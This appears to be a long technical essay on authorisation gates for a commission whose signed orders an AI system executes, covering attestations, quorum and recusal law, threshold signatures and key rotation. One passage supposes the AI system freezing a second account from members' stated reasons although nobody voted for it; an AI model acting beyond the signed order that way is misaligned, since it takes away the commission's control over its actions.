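A member's signature can be an approval, which expresses agreement, or an attestation, which confirms what the body decided. A gate cannot distinguish the two, so the designer has to decide which one members are giving before setting a threshold.

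### Approvals and attestations in court

Section 315 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires every judge who took part in a decision to attest to the judgment by signing it, including judges in the minority. If a judge is unable to sign, the presiding judge notes the reason below the judgment. Under section 130b, the judges can sign an electronic judgment by each adding their name and a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one.

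The Munich Higher Regional Court explained in a 2023 ruling, available in Bavaria's online law database, Gesetze Bayern, that a judge who signs the record of a hearing takes responsibility for it being correct and complete. A judge cannot do this before the recorded event has happened. The same applies to votes. A member can approve a text before voting for it, but an attestation of the vote is false if it is dated before the vote. The members' devices should therefore not offer an attestation until the secretary has recorded the result.

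In US federal appeals courts, judges express agreement by writing or joining an opinion, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. The clerk then prepares, signs and enters the judgment under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. A gate built on this practice would check only the clerk's signature, so it would have all the risks of a single office key.

### What the threshold counts

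If members sign only to approve, a missing signature could mean almost anything:

| What the member did | Approval | Attestation | Labelled statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | Signature | Signature | "I approve" |
| Voted no | Nothing | Signature | "I dissent" |
| Abstained | Nothing | Signature | "I abstain" |
| Stayed away | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Took part but will not sign | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

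If the example commission's gate requires three attestations instead of three approvals, lawful 2–1 orders go through, because the outvoted member supplies the third signature by attesting that the order passed. When four or five members vote, the majority can supply all three signatures. If an order fails, no honest member will attest that it passed.

The weakness of this method is that it relies more on the signers' honesty. After losing a vote 2–3, A and B need only one colleague to sign a false statement of the result, knowingly or without reading it. If signatures recorded approval instead, they would need a colleague to support the order itself.

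The text each member signs has to state what the signature means. Otherwise D might sign to confirm that the minutes are accurate, and a clerk could add that signature to A's and B's approvals to make three. A field reading "I approve", "the commission adopted this", "I dissent" or "I abstain" prevents this, because each statement produces a different hash.

The commission's gate should count only approvals, so that nobody can change the result by withholding a dissent, as they could when the gate compared yes and no ballots. D's dissent should include the hash of the order, so that nobody can attach the dissent to another decision. D may want several days to write it, and the gate doesn't need to wait.

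### When an outvoted member refuses to sign

A single outvoted member can stop the order by not attesting if the gate requires attestations from everyone who took part. If the gate requires only three attestations from the commission, that member can stop the order only when exactly three members took part.

German law gives an outvoted judge no right to refuse to sign, but that legal duty is little help when a gate requires one more signature at midnight. Nor can the presiding judge simply note that the judge is unable to sign, because German lawyers generally don't count unwillingness as inability. Even real absences cause disputes. In another case in Gesetze Bayern, a plaintiff argued that leaving the court did not by itself make a judge unable to sign, citing case law under which even a move to the prosecution service was not enough.

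Austria avoids most of this by having only the presiding judge sign the written judgment for the court's files (JUSLINE, *§ 418 ZPO*). If the presiding judge is permanently unable to sign, another member of the panel signs and notes the reason. The other judges can't obstruct the judgment by refusing to sign, but a gate that copied this rule would let anyone with the presiding judge's key issue a judgment.

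A commission could accept a signed note in place of one missing attestation if two members have attested themselves. But the chair and one ally could then lose a vote 2–3, claim that a third member, C, was the only other person present, and explain C's missing attestation with a note that C had fallen ill. The gate should therefore send the note to C and hold the order for an hour or so. If C disputes the note, a person outside the commission decides what happened. A member who wants to obstruct a lawful 2–1 order then has to sign a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

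The commission doesn't need this system if a payments officer carries out its occasional 2–1 orders. Attestations suit courts better, because their panels are small and 2–1 judgments are common.

### Signed refusals in EP-QUORUM

Schrock's EP-QUORUM lets an approver sign a refusal instead of not responding. The refusal covers the same details of the proposed action as an approval would, with the decision marked "denied". This gives the dissenter lasting proof of having objected, and nobody can later claim that the dissenter never saw the order.

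A refusal also ends the attempt, because "denied" is a final state in the Schrock draft on which EP-QUORUM builds. That makes sense for a company in which two managers must approve a payment, since an employee should not be able to keep the request open until a manager who refused gives in.

In a body that decides by majority, letting one signed refusal end the attempt gives every member a veto. Suppose D signs a refusal at 10:01, and A, B and C are ready to approve at 10:02. Their three votes would carry the order, but the attempt is already over. If each of the five commissioners can vote yes, no or abstain, 51 voting patterns have at least three yes votes, and 35 of those include at least one no vote. All 35 of these lawful orders fail if everyone who votes no signs a refusal in time.

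Silence does not end the attempt as a refusal does. The draft accepts three approvals from five eligible members and treats the other two as not having contributed. A member who disagrees therefore has much more effect by refusing than by staying away, and has a reason to refuse before the third approval arrives, since Schrock's diagram shows no way to get from "approved" to "denied". The commission could start a new attempt, but D could refuse again. The secretary could not leave D off the list either, because the gate checks that the list matches the one its policy requires.

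The draft's verification steps also count approvals but don't check for refusals. A gate that received only the three approvals could accept the order even though the server collecting the signatures had recorded the attempt as denied. A lawful order might then succeed or fail depending on which component handled it.

A better rule for a majority body is to end the attempt only when approval has become impossible. If k of n members must approve, that happens after

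n − k + 1

refusals. For the commission this is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, and for the Federal Election Commission's four-of-six rule it is also 3. Refusals can then end a hopeless attempt early without changing the result of any vote. If members may change their minds, the commission should start a new attempt with a new one-time number. Schrock's rule remains right for a member with a genuine veto, such as a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

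Schrock also suggests that whoever relies on the approvals can weigh a refusal as evidence against the action. Neither a bank nor an AI system should do this with an ordinary dissent. D has already voted, and an AI system that hesitated whenever D objected would in effect give D a second vote. But if D signs a statement that the commission never met, D is disputing whether the order is real, and the gate should hold the order and alert a person.

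### Keeping the votes secret

German judges must keep deliberations and votes secret, even after they leave office. Section 315 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires every judge who took part in a decision to sign it, so the signatures look the same after a unanimous decision as after a 2–1 split. Hiding the split therefore takes no special cryptography. If only the judges who approved the decision signed, anyone could identify the minority by comparing the signatures with the list of judges who heard the case.

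Germany generally keeps judges' votes secret, but a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court may publish a separate opinion disagreeing with the decision or its reasons, and the court may disclose the vote count. The gate's records should therefore allow a signed dissent without requiring one.

Members may also need to hide their votes from each other until all have voted. When people approve an important decision in a fixed sequence, Schrock recommends showing each person what the earlier ones decided. German courts, more worried about influence, have junior judges vote before senior ones and the presiding judge vote last. A body with a strong chair should probably do the same, and its software should not show the chair's vote first.

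### Threshold signatures with private accountability

Attestations keep votes secret, but they don't prove that enough members agreed. FROST signatures prove that enough key shares were used, but investigators of a corrupt order could identify the signers only from the coordinator's log. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Boneh and Komlo proposed TAPS, a scheme in which the public learns nothing about the signers but someone with a secret tracing key can identify them.

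Their general construction works roughly as follows:

1. Enough members sign the order using a scheme that identifies each signer.
2. A computer called the combiner encrypts the result so that only the tracing key can open it.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted text contains a valid signature from enough members without revealing which ones.

The gate checks the proof against one public key. The tracer can later decrypt the signature and read the list of signers. A group of members can't make the trace point to people who didn't sign.

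This general version is slow, so Boneh and Komlo also built two practical ones from Schnorr signatures. In the simpler one, a signature for n members contains n + 4 curve points and 2n + 5 numbers. For five members, that is 24 values, or about 770 bytes at 32 bytes each. The other version produces much shorter signatures for large groups, but tracing them takes longer, so the simpler version suits a small commission better.

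TAPS also hides the threshold, which is of little use to a public body whose voting rule is in a statute. Hiding the signers' names is more useful. A three-judge court could require two approvals, so that one outvoted judge could not block an order. The gate could verify that a majority had agreed without identifying which two judges had approved, so the order would not expose the judge who dissented.

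The combiner learns who signed. If its secret key leaks, an attacker still can't forge a signature or frame anyone, but may learn how the judges voted. One of the judges' own devices should therefore do the combining, since the judges already know each other's votes. The trace identifies the judges who signed, but doesn't show whether the remaining judge dissented or was absent.

Whoever holds the whole tracing key can secretly trace old orders to their signers. The chair could use it to punish colleagues, and a hostile government could use it to find the judges who ruled against it. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticizes TAPS for leaving tracing unrestrained and proposes that witnesses take part. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) would spread the tracing among several parties instead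 of trusting one.

Boneh and Komlo already allow for splitting the tracing key. The president of a higher court, a parliamentary ombudsman and an independent judicial council could each hold a share, and any two of them could trace an order after a court had authorized the trace. They should decrypt that one signature jointly without reassembling the key, because the whole key could be used to trace every other order too. This would not protect the judges if the government can pressure two of the three shareholders.

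A court should adopt TAPS only if its law allows someone to uncover a vote. If the law always forbids this, the court should destroy the tracing key or use attestations.

### Agreement on the result but not the reasons

A majority for suspending payments may not be a majority for any particular order. Suppose the commissioners take these positions:

| Member | Suspend payments? | For how long? | Why? |
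|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 14 days | Suspected fraud |
| B | Yes | 14 days | Suspected sanctions breach |
| C | Yes | 7 days | Suspected fraud |
| D | No | – | – |
| E | No | – | – |

Members A, B and C all want to suspend outgoing payments for at least a week, but only two of them want the suspension to last fourteen days and only two suspect fraud. The text that all three can sign therefore suspends outgoing payments from 7 to 14 December and gives no reason.

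German courts have a similar rule for sums of money. If three judges would award €10,000, €8,000 and €5,000, the vote for €10,000 also counts towards €8,000, which then has a majority. Software could work out the seven-day suspension in the same way, but A and B would still have to sign the seven-day text themselves, because they may not accept it. A, for example, may think that a week is worse than nothing, because it warns the account holder without leaving time to finish the investigation.

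Sometimes there is no common text. If A wants to freeze account 4417, B account 4418 and C account 4419, all three want a freeze, but the AI system has no order to carry out.

If an order has a "reasons" field, members who agree on the order but not on the reasons will sign different texts. For example, if A and C sign a record containing the hash of a decision about fraud, and B signs a record containing the hash of a decision about sanctions, the gate receives only two matching signatures. The members should instead sign only the operative part of the order. Each can then sign a separate statement of reasons that includes the order's hash.

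This also limits what the AI system may do. If it read A's and C's reasons, it might conclude that a second account used in the same suspected fraud should also be frozen. But only two members gave that reason, and no member voted to freeze the second account.

Some bodies can't separate the reasons in this way. Under the rule in *BASF*, A, B and C would have no valid decision until they agreed on a common explanation, and the order should then include a hash of that explanation. In US appeals courts, by contrast, a majority can agree on the judgment while its members give different reasons.

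The commission votes on the order itself. If members instead signed their findings and the AI system worked out the result, it could act against the view of most members. Suppose the law allows a suspension only if fraud is likely and the money is about to leave the account. A finds that both are true, B and C find only that fraud is likely, and D and E find only that the money is about to leave. Each finding has three signatures, so the AI system would suspend payments, although A is the only member who thinks the law allows it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox.

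But some bodies do decide question by question. In Germany, a judge who is outvoted on one question must still vote on the next. Suppose three judges hear a case. The first thinks the court has no jurisdiction but that the claimant is otherwise right. The second accepts jurisdiction and sides with the claimant. The third accepts jurisdiction but thinks the claimant is wrong. The claimant wins on both questions by two votes to one, yet only the second judge would have reached that result alone. A gate requiring two judges to approve the judgment would therefore block it if they signed honestly, although all three could truthfully attest that the court had decided it.

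## Handling recusals, disqualified members and substitutes

If C owns shares in the company that holds account 4417, C has to withdraw from the case, which lawyers call recusal. The commission can't cancel C's key, because C may still need it to sign orders about other accounts. The commission's standing roster only lists who holds office, so the gate also needs a case roster, a signed list of the people who may act in case 2026-183.

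With a case roster, the gate could ignore the signature of C, the disqualified member, and count the others. But the order could still be invalid, because US courts have set aside decisions that had enough valid votes without the disqualified member's.

### Enough good votes and a void decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nguyen v. United States* (2003) concerned two people convicted of drug offences in Guam. Three judges had unanimously upheld their convictions on appeal. Two were federal appeals judges with life tenure. The third, the chief judge of the District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands, served a ten-year term and was not legally allowed to sit on the appeals court.

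The government argued that the two qualified judges were enough, since two are a quorum of a three-judge panel. The Court disagreed, five votes to four, and sent the appeals back for a new panel to hear. The statute requires a panel to begin with three judges, and this one had never had three who were eligible. Even the defendants' express consent could not have made the panel valid.

The dissenters objected that the defendants had known who was on the panel more than a week before the hearing and complained only after losing. They saw no unfairness in the result and thought a second appeal would waste public money. The majority accepted that some defects are harmless. In an older case, a judge assigned to replace a disabled colleague had in fact replaced a dead one, and the judge's acts stood. That case differed because the judge could have been properly appointed, whereas nobody could lawfully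 have put the Mariana Islands judge on the panel.

As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille approved the request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, he was chief justice of Pennsylvania when the state's supreme court reinstated Williams's death sentence. All six justices who took part agreed on the result, so it would have been the same without Castille's vote. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court still set the decision aside, holding that a judge's unconstitutional failure to withdraw is an error whether or not the judge's vote was decisive.

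The Court reasoned that judges influence each other. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, it called it "neither possible nor productive" to ask whether Castille had swayed colleagues during confidential deliberations. A lopsided vote might only mean that the disqualified judge had been persuasive. Pennsylvania pointed out that the same colleagues might still be influenced by him at a rehearing. The Court replied that an imperfect remedy was better than none.

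A disqualified member's participation can also invalidate a commission's decision. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to reconsider a case without its chairman, who had given a speech that seemed to prejudge it. The court reasoned that nobody can measure one member's influence on the rest.

A threshold signature scheme such as FROST makes this kind of error hard to find, because the gate can't check whether C signed. Boneh and Komlo's scheme would let an investigator trace C afterwards, but the account would already be frozen.

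Separate signatures would let the gate detect that C had signed, but not that C had argued for the suspension for an hour and then left the signing to A, B and D, which is close to what worried the Court in *Williams*. The commission can add a field to the order that reads "C took no part in the discussion or the vote". The gate can't check whether that is true, but A, B and D would each have to sign it, and a court could later question them about it.

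### How recusals change the quorum

The effect of a recusal depends on what the quorum is a fraction of. A recused member still holds a seat and is still in office, but is not eligible to act in this case. On the five-seat commission, the number of eligible members who must take part is:

| In office | Recused | Eligible | Majority of all seats | Majority of those in office | Majority of those eligible |
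|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | cannot act | cannot act | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | cannot act | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | cannot act | cannot act | 1 |

A full commission can still act after two recusals under every reading. Under the first two readings, though, all three remaining members must attend, so any of them can block a decision by staying away. If a seat is already vacant, a second recusal stops the commission unless the quorum is a majority of eligible members. That reading allows the commission to act with the fewest members, but in the last row it lets one person decide alone.

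The FTC chose the last reading in 2005. It had previously followed the common-law rule that the Supreme Court approved in *Flotill*, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?* The firm's *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* (2018) points out that under the new rule the agency could act by a vote of 1–0.

The Securities and Exchange Commission has a more cautious rule, *Quorum of the Commission* (1995) in the Code of Federal Regulations. It normally requires three members but accepts two if disqualifications leave exactly two. The exception does not apply if they leave only one.

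A recusal can be a bigger obstacle than a resignation. Bednar and Phillips describe a rule that requires five votes for certain actions by the Federal Reserve Board, or a unanimous vote if fewer than five members are in office. Read literally, the rule prevents a five-member board with one recused member from taking those actions, because only four members can vote. If the recused member resigned, the same four could act by unanimous vote.

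The example commission's gate requires three approvals however many members attend, so a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. With C recused, A and B need a third approval from D or E. If E also withdraws, only D can provide it, and if D votes no, the 2–1 order goes to the payments officer.

### When recusals leave no quorum

The US Supreme Court has nine seats and a quorum of six. In May 2025 it lacked a quorum for a petition in a copyright suit against the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, Oprah Winfrey and several companies, whom a lower court had cleared of plagiarism. Only four justices were available to hear the petition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) names the five who took no part but gives no reasons.

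By statute, if the qualified justices think the Court won't be able to hear the case in its next term either, the Court must affirm the lower court's judgment, with the same effect as a tie. The four justices affirmed, so the defendants' victory stood. If a case is one of the few that come directly from a trial court, the Chief Justice can instead send it to a federal appeals court, whose decision is final, under the U.S. Code's *Quorum of Supreme Court justices absent*.

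A gate that required six participating justices would have rejected the order in the Coates case, although the order was lawful. The gate would need a separate type of order for cases without a quorum. Fewer members could sign such an order, but it could have only the effect that the statute prescribes. If the example commission's statute prescribes no effect for such cases, the AI system has to leave account 4417 as it is.

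When everyone who could decide a case has a conflict, the rule of necessity allows disqualified judges to sit, because otherwise nobody could hear it. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a financial interest. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), it gave a similar reason for refusing to disqualify the whole FTC, since no other agency could have heard the complaint.

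The rule of necessity did not apply in the Coates case because the statute provided an outcome without the five justices. The gate should therefore never treat a shortage of eligible signers as proof of necessity. Otherwise, three commissioners with conflicts of interest could sign just by pointing out that their two colleagues were too few. A court or another outside authority should sign a declaration that nobody else can decide the case, and the case roster should refer to that declaration.

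The declaration also has to state how many disqualified members may return. California's conflict-of-interest rules for public officials readmit only as many as a decision requires and allow them to be chosen by random draw. If the commission needs three members and has two eligible ones, it would draw one of the three with a conflict. This is safer than bringing back all three, who could outvote the two members without a conflict.

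### Who decides and who signs the case roster

Members usually know their own interests best, and most recusals are uncontested. Problems arise when a member refuses to withdraw. Williams had asked Castille to withdraw or to refer the question to the full court, and Castille refused both without explanation. US Supreme Court justices also decide for themselves whether to withdraw, and FindLaw notes that the Court's new conflict-checking software will not change this.

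In Germany, when a party challenges a judge, that judge's court decides the challenge without them (section 45 of the Code of Civil Procedure). If too few judges remain, the next higher court decides. Letting the remaining members decide works reasonably well for courts but is risky for a divided commission. Suppose A, B and D of a five-member commission meet while C and E are away, and vote 2–1 to exclude C and E from the case. The two who voted for exclusion then keep their majority for the rest of the case, even after C and E return. If the quorum is a majority of those eligible, the exclusions also lower it from three to two.

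An ethics official or judge whom no commissioner can dismiss should decide contested recusals on the commission. C should stay out of the discussion until that decision, since an order C helped shape may be void even if C never signs it. A, B, D and E can go ahead in the meantime if three of them agree.

The case roster would then come about as follows:

1. The secretary compares the parties with each member's list of financial interests and former employers.
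2. Each member signs either a declaration of no known conflict or a withdrawal.
3. The ethics official rules on any dispute.
4. The secretary and the ethics official both sign the roster, which lists the eligible members, the recused members, any substitutes, the number of approvals required and a version number.
5. The gate checks that everyone on it is either on the standing roster or a properly appointed substitute.

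Step 4 requires both signatures so that the secretary cannot remove a commissioner alone. C's signature should be enough to take C off the list, but it should never lower the number of approvals required. Otherwise, a thief with C's phone could withdraw C from the case and let fewer of the remaining members approve an order.

### Adding a substitute

Courts often have a way to replace a recused member, but many commissions do not, and the gate should not create one for them. The body's law has to specify who may choose the substitute and from what group. The person who makes the choice signs an appointment naming the case, the member to be replaced, the substitute and the substitute's public key.

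*Nguyen* shows why the gate should check the group as well as the signature. The chief judge of the appeals court had invited the substitute, so the appointment would have carried a genuine signature from the right official. The statute allowed "district judges" from within the circuit, and the substitute had that title. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that on a literal reading, state district judges in Alaska or Nevada would qualify too. Software that matched job titles would also have accepted the substitute. A register of judges from the courts the statute lists would have excluded the substitute, as long as someone other than the chief judge maintained it.

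A majority of the judges on a federal appeals panel must normally belong to that court, with an exception when the court's own judges cannot sit because of recusal or disqualification. The gate can apply this exception only if it has the reason for a judge's absence, so the case roster should give that reason in a fixed field.

A substitute should join before the members deliberate. If the substitute arrives after the discussion and merely signs, the order has the right number of signatures, but one signer took no part in the decision. The members should then discuss the case again with the substitute and sign a new text.

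### Conflicts that come to light late

In January 2026 Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from *Chevron USA v. Plaquemines Parish* days before oral argument. The Supreme Court's clerk explained the timing in a letter to the lawyers (Harris 2026). Alito had a financial interest in ConocoPhillips, the parent company of Burlington Resources. He had initially decided not to recuse because Burlington had withdrawn from the Supreme Court case in June 2025, but later briefs showed that it was still a party in the trial court. According to the Miami Herald, Alito had taken part when the Court agreed to hear the case. The other justices decided it 8–0.

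The Court announced its conflict-checking software a month later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Revisions to Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) require parties to list stock ticker symbols, and SCOTUSblog reports that the software compares parties and lawyers with lists from each justice's chambers. Guillén (2026), in *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss*, writes that the software was not a direct response to Alito's withdrawal. It might not have helped much there, because Alito already knew about Burlington and the mistake was thinking that the company was out of the case.

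Recusal advice can also be wrong. Richard Glick, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, had promised to stay out of cases involving a former employer, Avangrid. Utility Dive reports that an ethics official first told him the restriction ended in February 2018, then corrected the date to November 2019. His staff had to search for every vote since 2018 that involved Avangrid. Such a search would take seconds with separate signatures and case rosters on file, but with anonymous threshold signatures the staff would have to rely on other records.

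How to treat existing signatures depends on how far the order has gone. If C's conflict emerges before the gate has accepted the order, the secretary issues a new case roster without C. The order contains a hash of the old roster, so all three signatures stop counting. This is inconvenient but right, because C may have persuaded A and B. They should reconsider the case without C and sign again if they still agree.

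If the suspension has already begun, the gate shouldn't cancel it automatically, because a forged or trivial claim about C's shares would then be enough to release the money. The ethics official could instead sign a notice that gives the remaining members 48 hours to vote again. The suspension continues if three of them confirm it under a new order, and otherwise it ends. A court can still grant a stay sooner. After the fourteen days, the gate has no further role, and the account holder's remedy is a lawsuit.

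The account holder may also know about C's shares and keep quiet until after losing, as the dissenters in *Nguyen* complained. The commission could set a deadline for objections, but announcing the roster before a surprise freeze would warn the account holder. It could instead send the roster with the notice of suspension and allow three days to object. A deadline still may not protect the order from a defect as serious as the one in *Nguyen*.

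### Three ways to keep a recused member out

A designer can enforce a recusal with a new key for each case, an exclusion list at the gate, or separate signatures checked against the case roster:

| | Case-specific shared key | Exclusion list | Case roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops C | C receives no share | Gate ignores C's signature | C is not on the list |
| If the update never arrives | Order waits | C's signature counts | Order waits |
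| Signers stay hidden from the gate | Yes | No | No |
| Work for each case | Joint key setup | One entry per recusal | One signed list |
| If a conflict emerges late | New key for the others | One more entry | New list and new signatures |

An exclusion list is the easiest option to add to an existing gate, but C can still sign if an attacker blocks the update or the secretary forgets to send it. If C's conflict emerges late, A's and B's earlier signatures also remain valid unless the gate is configured to reject them.

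Case-specific keys suit a court that must hide its judges' votes. The eligible judges create a shared key for one case, and the gate can verify that C's share is not in the signature without identifying whose shares are. However, the judges must set up a new key together for every case. The court also loses the main advantage of a threshold signature, a public key that never changes, so someone has to register each case's key with the gate. If that person can register any key, the arrangement is no safer than a case roster with one signer.

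Separate signatures and a case roster suit the commission better. Its members don't need to hide their votes, and if the roster is missing, the order waits instead of going through with C's signature on it.

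## Replacing keys when members join, leave, die or are removed

A recused member keeps their key for the next case, but a member who leaves the commission has to lose it for good. Suppose E's term ends on 31 December 2026 and F takes the seat. From 1 January the gate should accept F's approval and reject E's.

If the commission has a shared key, the members can reshare it without changing the public key. If members sign separately, the commission gives the gate a new roster. Resharing avoids an update to the gate, but it has a weakness that matters for small bodies with high turnover.

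### Resharing under the same public key

Repeating the joint key generation would produce a different public key. *Pivot* (2026), a design for another kind of service that runs on a shared key, describes how to move the existing key to a new group without ever assembling it. For the commission, the steps are:

1. At least three old members take part. Each multiplies their share by the coefficient from Shamir's method, and these weighted shares add up to the key.
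2. Each picks a fresh random polynomial with the weighted share as its constant term, and privately sends every new member one value of it.
3. Each proves that the constant term is correct. Otherwise an old member could send values that are consistent with each other but change the key.
4. Each new member adds up the values received. The sum is the new share.

In the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 17, the key was 7, and A, B and C held the shares 11, 0 and 8. Their weighted shares are 3 × 11 = 33 (or 16), −3 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 8 = 8. They might choose these polynomials:

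- A: 16 + 2x + 5x²
- B: 0 + 4x + x²
- C: 8 + 5x + 5x²

The sum is 24 + 11x + 11x², and 24 is 7 modulo 17, so the key is unchanged. The new shares are 12 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C, 6 for D and 14 for F, who takes E's place at x = 5. C, D and F can now recover 10 × 3 − 15 × 6 + 6 × 14 = 24, which is again 7 modulo 17. If E uses the old share of 13 in place of F's, the result is 18, or 1 modulo 17, the wrong key.

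Handing E's old share to F would be simpler but unsafe, as Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains. An attacker who copies A's and B's shares in December and F's in January has three shares that can be combined, even if the attacker never controls more than two members at a time.

A similar problem arises during resharing, because an attacker might control two members of the old group and two of the new one. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves this by temporarily raising the number of shares needed. In the commission's case, the members would first convert their shares into weaker ones, so that five are needed instead of three. The new group would then add a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero, which changes every share but not the key. Finally, the members would convert the shares back so that three are enough again.

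The handover needs more cooperation than signing an ordinary order. Three honest members are enough to complete it, but with up to two dishonest members, CHURP, the protocol by Maram and colleagues, guarantees completion only if all five old members take part. If E has died, two dishonest members among the remaining four could block it. CHURP's published code is a research prototype that its developers say is not meant for deployment.

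### Three former members with old shares

Resharing is secure only if members delete their old shares. Suppose A, B and C leave the commission over the next few years, and each keeps a copy of the share they held in December 2026. However often their successors reshare the key, the three old shares still reconstruct it: 3 × 11 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. A, B and C can therefore sign a new order with the current date, and the gate that receives it cannot distinguish their signature from the commission's.

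*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a routine refresh in which members add random shares of zero to their own. It concludes that "old shares become useless", which is true of one or two old shares, but three from the same period still determine the key.

Resharing every day instead of every year would not help against A, B and C, because they served at the same time and would still have held three matching shares at some point. It would stop a thief who steals one share this month and two more next month, because those shares can't be combined.

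Old shares become a risk as soon as the first member leaves. Before E leaves, any three of the five members can sign, which makes ten possible groups. After F replaces E and the current members receive new shares, they can also form ten groups, but E can form six more with any two of A, B, C and D if all three kept their old shares. If A and B lose a vote, they may be able to get the third signature from E, who no longer has a vote.

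No member can prove that they deleted a share. E can show that a phone is empty but not that no backup exists. The commission could instead require hardware that creates and uses shares internally and cannot export them, then collect the device when a member leaves. This is much better evidence than a promise, although it relies on the manufacturer. The danger is also smaller in larger bodies. If a body of thirty requires sixteen signers, sixteen people who served together would all have to keep their shares and cooperate.

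The risk from former members ends completely only when the gate stops accepting the old public key. The members then have to create a new key and get it to every gate, which removes the main reason for choosing a threshold signature. A body that needs a stable public key could reshare after each departure and replace the key itself every few years, but it would have to accept the risk until each replacement.

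### Replacing the roster

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, has to solve a similar problem. A computer trusts updates signed with certain keys, and the developers need to change those keys without letting an attacker do the same. The computer accepts a new list of top-level keys only if it has signatures from enough keys on the old list and enough keys on the new one.

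Suppose the commission's roster number 12 lists A to E, and number 13 replaces E with F. The change would work as follows:

1. The secretary draws up roster 13 with each member's public key and term of office, the number of signatures required and an expiry date.
2. At least three members on roster 12 and three on roster 13 sign it. A, B and C are on both, so their three signatures are enough.
3. The gate checks those signatures and checks that the new number is exactly one higher than the old one. This prevents anyone from bringing back roster 11, which may list a member who has since been dismissed.
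4. The gate saves roster 13 and stops accepting new orders signed under roster 12.

A gate that has been offline for a year must fetch each roster it missed and check them in order. It has to get its very first roster some other way, for instance from an official who installs it in person.

Under these rules F does not have to sign roster 13. The commission should require F's signature anyway, to show that F's key works. Someone should also confirm in person that the key belongs to F, because otherwise the secretary could list a key of their own under F's name.

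Removing E from the roster makes E's key useless once the gate receives the new roster, whether or not E deletes the key. But if an attacker keeps roster 13 from reaching the gate, E's signature still counts until roster 12 expires. A thirty-day expiry would limit this, but the members would have to sign a new roster every month, and a gate whose roster had expired would accept no orders.

| | Resharing | New roster |
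|---|---|---|
| What each gate must receive | Nothing | The new roster |
| Old members who must cooperate | Three, or five for a guaranteed handover | Three |
| Former members who kept their secrets | Three from the same period can sign | Cannot sign once the gate has the new roster |
| Checking an old order years later | Same public key | Needs the roster in force at the time |

The commission has to keep its old rosters, with the dates each began and ended, so that the last check is possible. This is a small burden for a body with a few gates that accept updates, and it makes former members' keys useless.

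### How working bodies change their signers

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes the same approach for people who sign software. Several people in different places each hold an independent root key, and they come together to sign a new set of everyday keys. If one holder loses a root key, the others can sign a replacement.

The domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, has a single signing key at its root that software around the world relies on. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must attend before the hardware will sign. The volunteers hold physical keys to boxes containing the smart cards that activate the hardware, not shares of the signing key. ICANN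 can therefore replace a volunteer without changing the public key. Three former volunteers who kept copies of their box keys would still have to get into the building, but the arrangement requires everyone to trust whoever runs it.

Changing the root's public key is much harder than replacing a volunteer. ICANN delayed the first change by a year, to October 2018, because it found that some network operators' software was not ready.

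Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has a twelve-member Security Council that can change the network's software in an emergency if nine members sign. Under rules adopted in 2023, the network's token holders elect six members at a time for one-year terms. Software then replaces the outgoing members' keys with the winners' keys. Neither the six winners nor the six remaining members can reach nine signatures alone. Each member signs with a separate key, so someone who leaves doesn't keep a share of a common key. Nine members can also remove a colleague before the term ends.

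### A vote from a judge who has died

Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit died on 29 March 2018. Eleven days later the court issued an equal pay decision that named Reinhardt as its author. Dorf (2019), in *Might the SCOTUS be Wrong in its Unanimous Ruling that Dead Judges*, quotes a footnote in which the court explained that the judges had finished voting and the opinions were final before Reinhardt died. Counting Reinhardt, six of the eleven judges supported the opinion. Without that vote, five of ten did, and the other five agreed with the result for different reasons.

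The Supreme Court set the decision aside. According to Justia's *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), it reasoned that judges may generally change their position until their court releases its decision, and that Reinhardt no longer had the power to take part by then. Federal judges, the Court wrote, "are appointed for life, not for eternity". It relied on an earlier case about a judge who had taken senior status, a form of semi-retirement, before the decision came out. The ABA Journal's *9th Circuit can't count deceased judge's vote, Supreme Court rules* reports that senior judges could not take part in such cases at the time, and that the Court thought the argument applied to a dead judge "with equal if not greater force".

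A gate for such a court has to check whether the signers hold office when the decision takes effect, not when they sign. If A approves the commission's order at 10:02 and dies at 10:05, and C adds the third approval at 10:09, a gate following *Yovino* would reject the set of approvals. Blackburn and colleagues' design for payments similarly checks authority when a transaction is about to happen.

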